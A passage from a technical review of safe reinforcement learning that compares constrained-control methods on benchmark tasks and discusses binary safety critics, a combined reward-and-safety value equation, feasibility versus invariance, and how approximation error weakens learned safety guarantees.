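| SAC with a handcrafted CBF | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| CPO | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| MPC without constraints | 20.8 | 43.5 | 17.4 | 100 |

Only feasible policy iteration avoided violations on all four tasks. It scored between −0.25 and −0.01 on a scale where 0 is the reward of constrained MPC and −1 is the reward of a random policy. CPO scored slightly higher on the pendulum, and Lagrangian SAC on lane keeping, also without violations.

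The percentages are consistent with test grids of only 24, 23, 23 and 15 starting states, so the zeros are weak evidence about the states in between. The results for the handcrafted CBFs are not evidence against barrier functions in general, because if those functions had been valid and the policy had met their condition at every step, no run that started in the safe set could have violated a constraint. On four robot-navigation tasks with more state variables, Yang and colleagues report violations near zero, but not strictly zero.

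### A safety equation with only two values

A safety critic is a learned function of state and input that predicts whether the input leads to failure. Most safety critics use a discount factor to obtain a contraction. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, remove the discount and allow only two values. For a deterministic system with finitely many inputs, b(x, u) is 1 if failure is unavoidable after applying u at x, and 0 otherwise. It satisfies

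b(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))·min over u′ of b(x′, u′),

where c now marks the failure states. This is the equation for the best constraint decay function with γ = 1, written for pairs of states and inputs.

Without the factor γ, the right-hand side is not a contraction. Both the correct b and the function that equals 1 everywhere solve the equation, so substituting them into the right-hand side leaves the distance between them unchanged, whereas a contraction would shrink it.

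Castellano and colleagues show what the other solutions look like. For any solution except the one that equals 1 everywhere, let C be the set of states with at least one input labelled 0. Then C is control invariant and contains no failure state, and every policy that avoids inputs labelled 1 keeps the system in C. In addition, no trajectory can enter C from outside. (Their proof covers outside states that are not failures, and their episodes end at a failure.)

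The solution may still classify feasible states as unsafe. For the wet-road car, one solution classifies a state as safe only if it would be feasible with the wall 10 metres nearer. The car cannot enter this smaller set from outside, because no input increases d − v²/10. This solution is safe to use, but it would classify a car at rest five metres from the wall as unsafe.

Known safe data can exclude such solutions. A solution that labels even one state safe cannot equal 1 everywhere. Because nothing can enter C from outside, C must also contain every state from which the system can reach the known safe state without failing. For instance, safe data that include a car at rest one metre from the wall exclude the solution with the wall 10 metres nearer. This argument assumes an exact solution, but a network satisfies the equation only on sampled transitions. Castellano and colleagues say only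 that safe data helped prevent collapse to the all-unsafe solution in their experiments.

The starting guess also matters. If every pair is initially labeled 0, then after k rounds the pairs labeled 1 are exactly those that lead to failure within k − 1 steps whatever inputs follow. A label never changes from 1 back to 0, so on a finite set of states the iteration stops at the correct b without needing a contraction.

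The learning algorithm works similarly. It fits a network to the safe data, then runs episodes in which it picks inputs at random from those the network classifies as safe. It labels the recorded transitions with the right-hand side of the equation, adds those labelled unsafe to the training data and retrains until the labels match the network's output on the whole data set.

Castellano and colleagues tested the binary method on an inverted pendulum with two state variables and five possible torques, where falling past the horizontal counts as failure. Over five training runs, it had fewer failures during training than a discounted Hamilton–Jacobi critic with γ = 0.9999. They describe its safety rate after training as perfect in the text and almost perfect in a caption. The discounted critic matched this rate only with its most conservative margins, which left the policy fewer inputs to choose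 from. The paper includes no evidence on larger systems.

### One equation for reward and safety

Rao and colleagues put reward and safety into a single value, so that one policy can maximise both without a separate filter. They use the opposite sign, with positive values for safe states. Leaving out the disturbances that they also model, their equation is

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ)·min{r, K·m} + γ·min{r + max over u′ of Q(x′, u′), K·S(x, u)}.

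Here r is the reward, m = −g is the safety margin, K is a scale factor, and S is the discounted safety value of the current policy. The term K·S caps the reward the policy can collect. If an input leads to a violation and S is negative enough, a larger reward cannot make that input attractive. The program learns S quickly and Q slowly so S keeps up with the changing policy.

For finite state spaces, Rao and colleagues prove convergence to the best reward among safe policies under several conditions. One is that K is large enough that the cap does not restrict safe behaviour. A sufficient value is (2 − γ)·R/((1 − γ)·δ), where R is the highest reward per step and δ is the lowest safety value in the viability kernel under the policies considered. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, K is 10,100. If the kernel includes a car at rest against the wall, δ is zero and no finite K satisfies this condition.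 Rao and colleagues also bound the loss of reward for a finite K, and show that this loss approaches zero as K grows if requiring a small safety margin reduces the reward only slightly.

S must also be negative, by some fixed margin, for every input that takes the system out of the viability kernel. Discounting can violate this condition. Suppose the car is moving at 12 m/s, 14.4 metres from the wall, and brakes at 4 m/s² for one step. It can no longer stop in time, but with γ = 0.99 the safety value of that input is about +0.95, even if the car brakes fully from then on. Raising γ to 0.9999 makes the value negative, but for the same δ it also makes the sufficient K about 100 times larger.

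Rao and colleagues tested the neural version on eleven simulated balancing and locomotion tasks with adversarial disturbances, using five training runs and 300 test episodes for each. The average cost per episode was at most 0.03 on every task and rounded to 0.00 on seven. A conventional safety filter also reached 0.00 on seven tasks, but its cost reached 0.35 on another. The joint method earned more reward than the filter on ten of the eleven tasks. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the strict invariance that their theory provides.

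### Is feasibility weaker than invariance?

With exact values, feasibility is no weaker a requirement than invariance, even though aggregation functions are defined without reference to invariant sets. By the earlier argument for all-time safety, a policy's feasible region is invariant under that policy, and the zero set of the best feasibility function is the viability kernel, which is control invariant. Feasible policy iteration also imposes invariance directly when it restricts the inputs inside the region.

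Feasibility functions make the safe set easier to find. A candidate CBF that fails its inequality somewhere may not describe any safe set, and the designer then has to look for another candidate. Every policy, however bad, has a feasibility function, and each recorded transition provides a training target for it. The function's values outside the feasible region also indicate which inputs delay a violation the longest, so the policy can improve before it is safe anywhere.

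The designer also does not have to choose a function κ, since any input is acceptable if the next state is feasible. But without κ, the car may again brake only at the last possible moment. Rao and colleagues criticise filters that intervene only near the boundary because their corrections are similarly abrupt and jittery.

### What approximation error does to the guarantee

The exact constraint decay function is zero at feasible states, but a network with a sigmoid output is always positive, so the user has to accept states where the output is below some threshold. The accepted set need not be invariant. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of invariance mainly to approximation and generalisation errors.

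Even a proven error bound gives only a temporary guarantee. Suppose a learned function F̂ satisfies the constraint decay equation to within δ at every state. Because the equation is a contraction, F̂ differs from the true F by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the difference can be as large as 0.1. Even where F̂ is zero, this bound rules out violations only for the next 229 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends this to 458 steps. In a continuous state space, this argument can't give a guarantee for all time with any positive δ.

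Maximising reward makes errors near the edge of the accepted region more harmful, because the most rewarding trajectories often run along that edge. If the learned edge at 12 m/s is half a metre too close to the wall, a car that starts braking there hits the wall at 2.2 m/s.

A permanent guarantee still requires a proof of invariance. For a fixed policy and threshold p, it is enough to prove that every state with F̂(x) ≤ p violates no constraint and leads to a next state where F̂ is again at most p. F̂ need not be accurate, because the proof depends only on the set of states where F̂(x) ≤ p. This is a discrete-time certificate, so the verifiers described earlier can check it, though they face the same difficulties in high dimensions.

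The neural experiments above did not include such a proof. The work on feasible policy iteration and on the binary critic compared learned regions with numerically computed ones on small systems, while Rao and colleagues counted violations in simulation. Yang and colleagues note that methods combining neural-network verification with Hamilton–Jacobi analysis often run into scaling limits again, and regard the problem as open.
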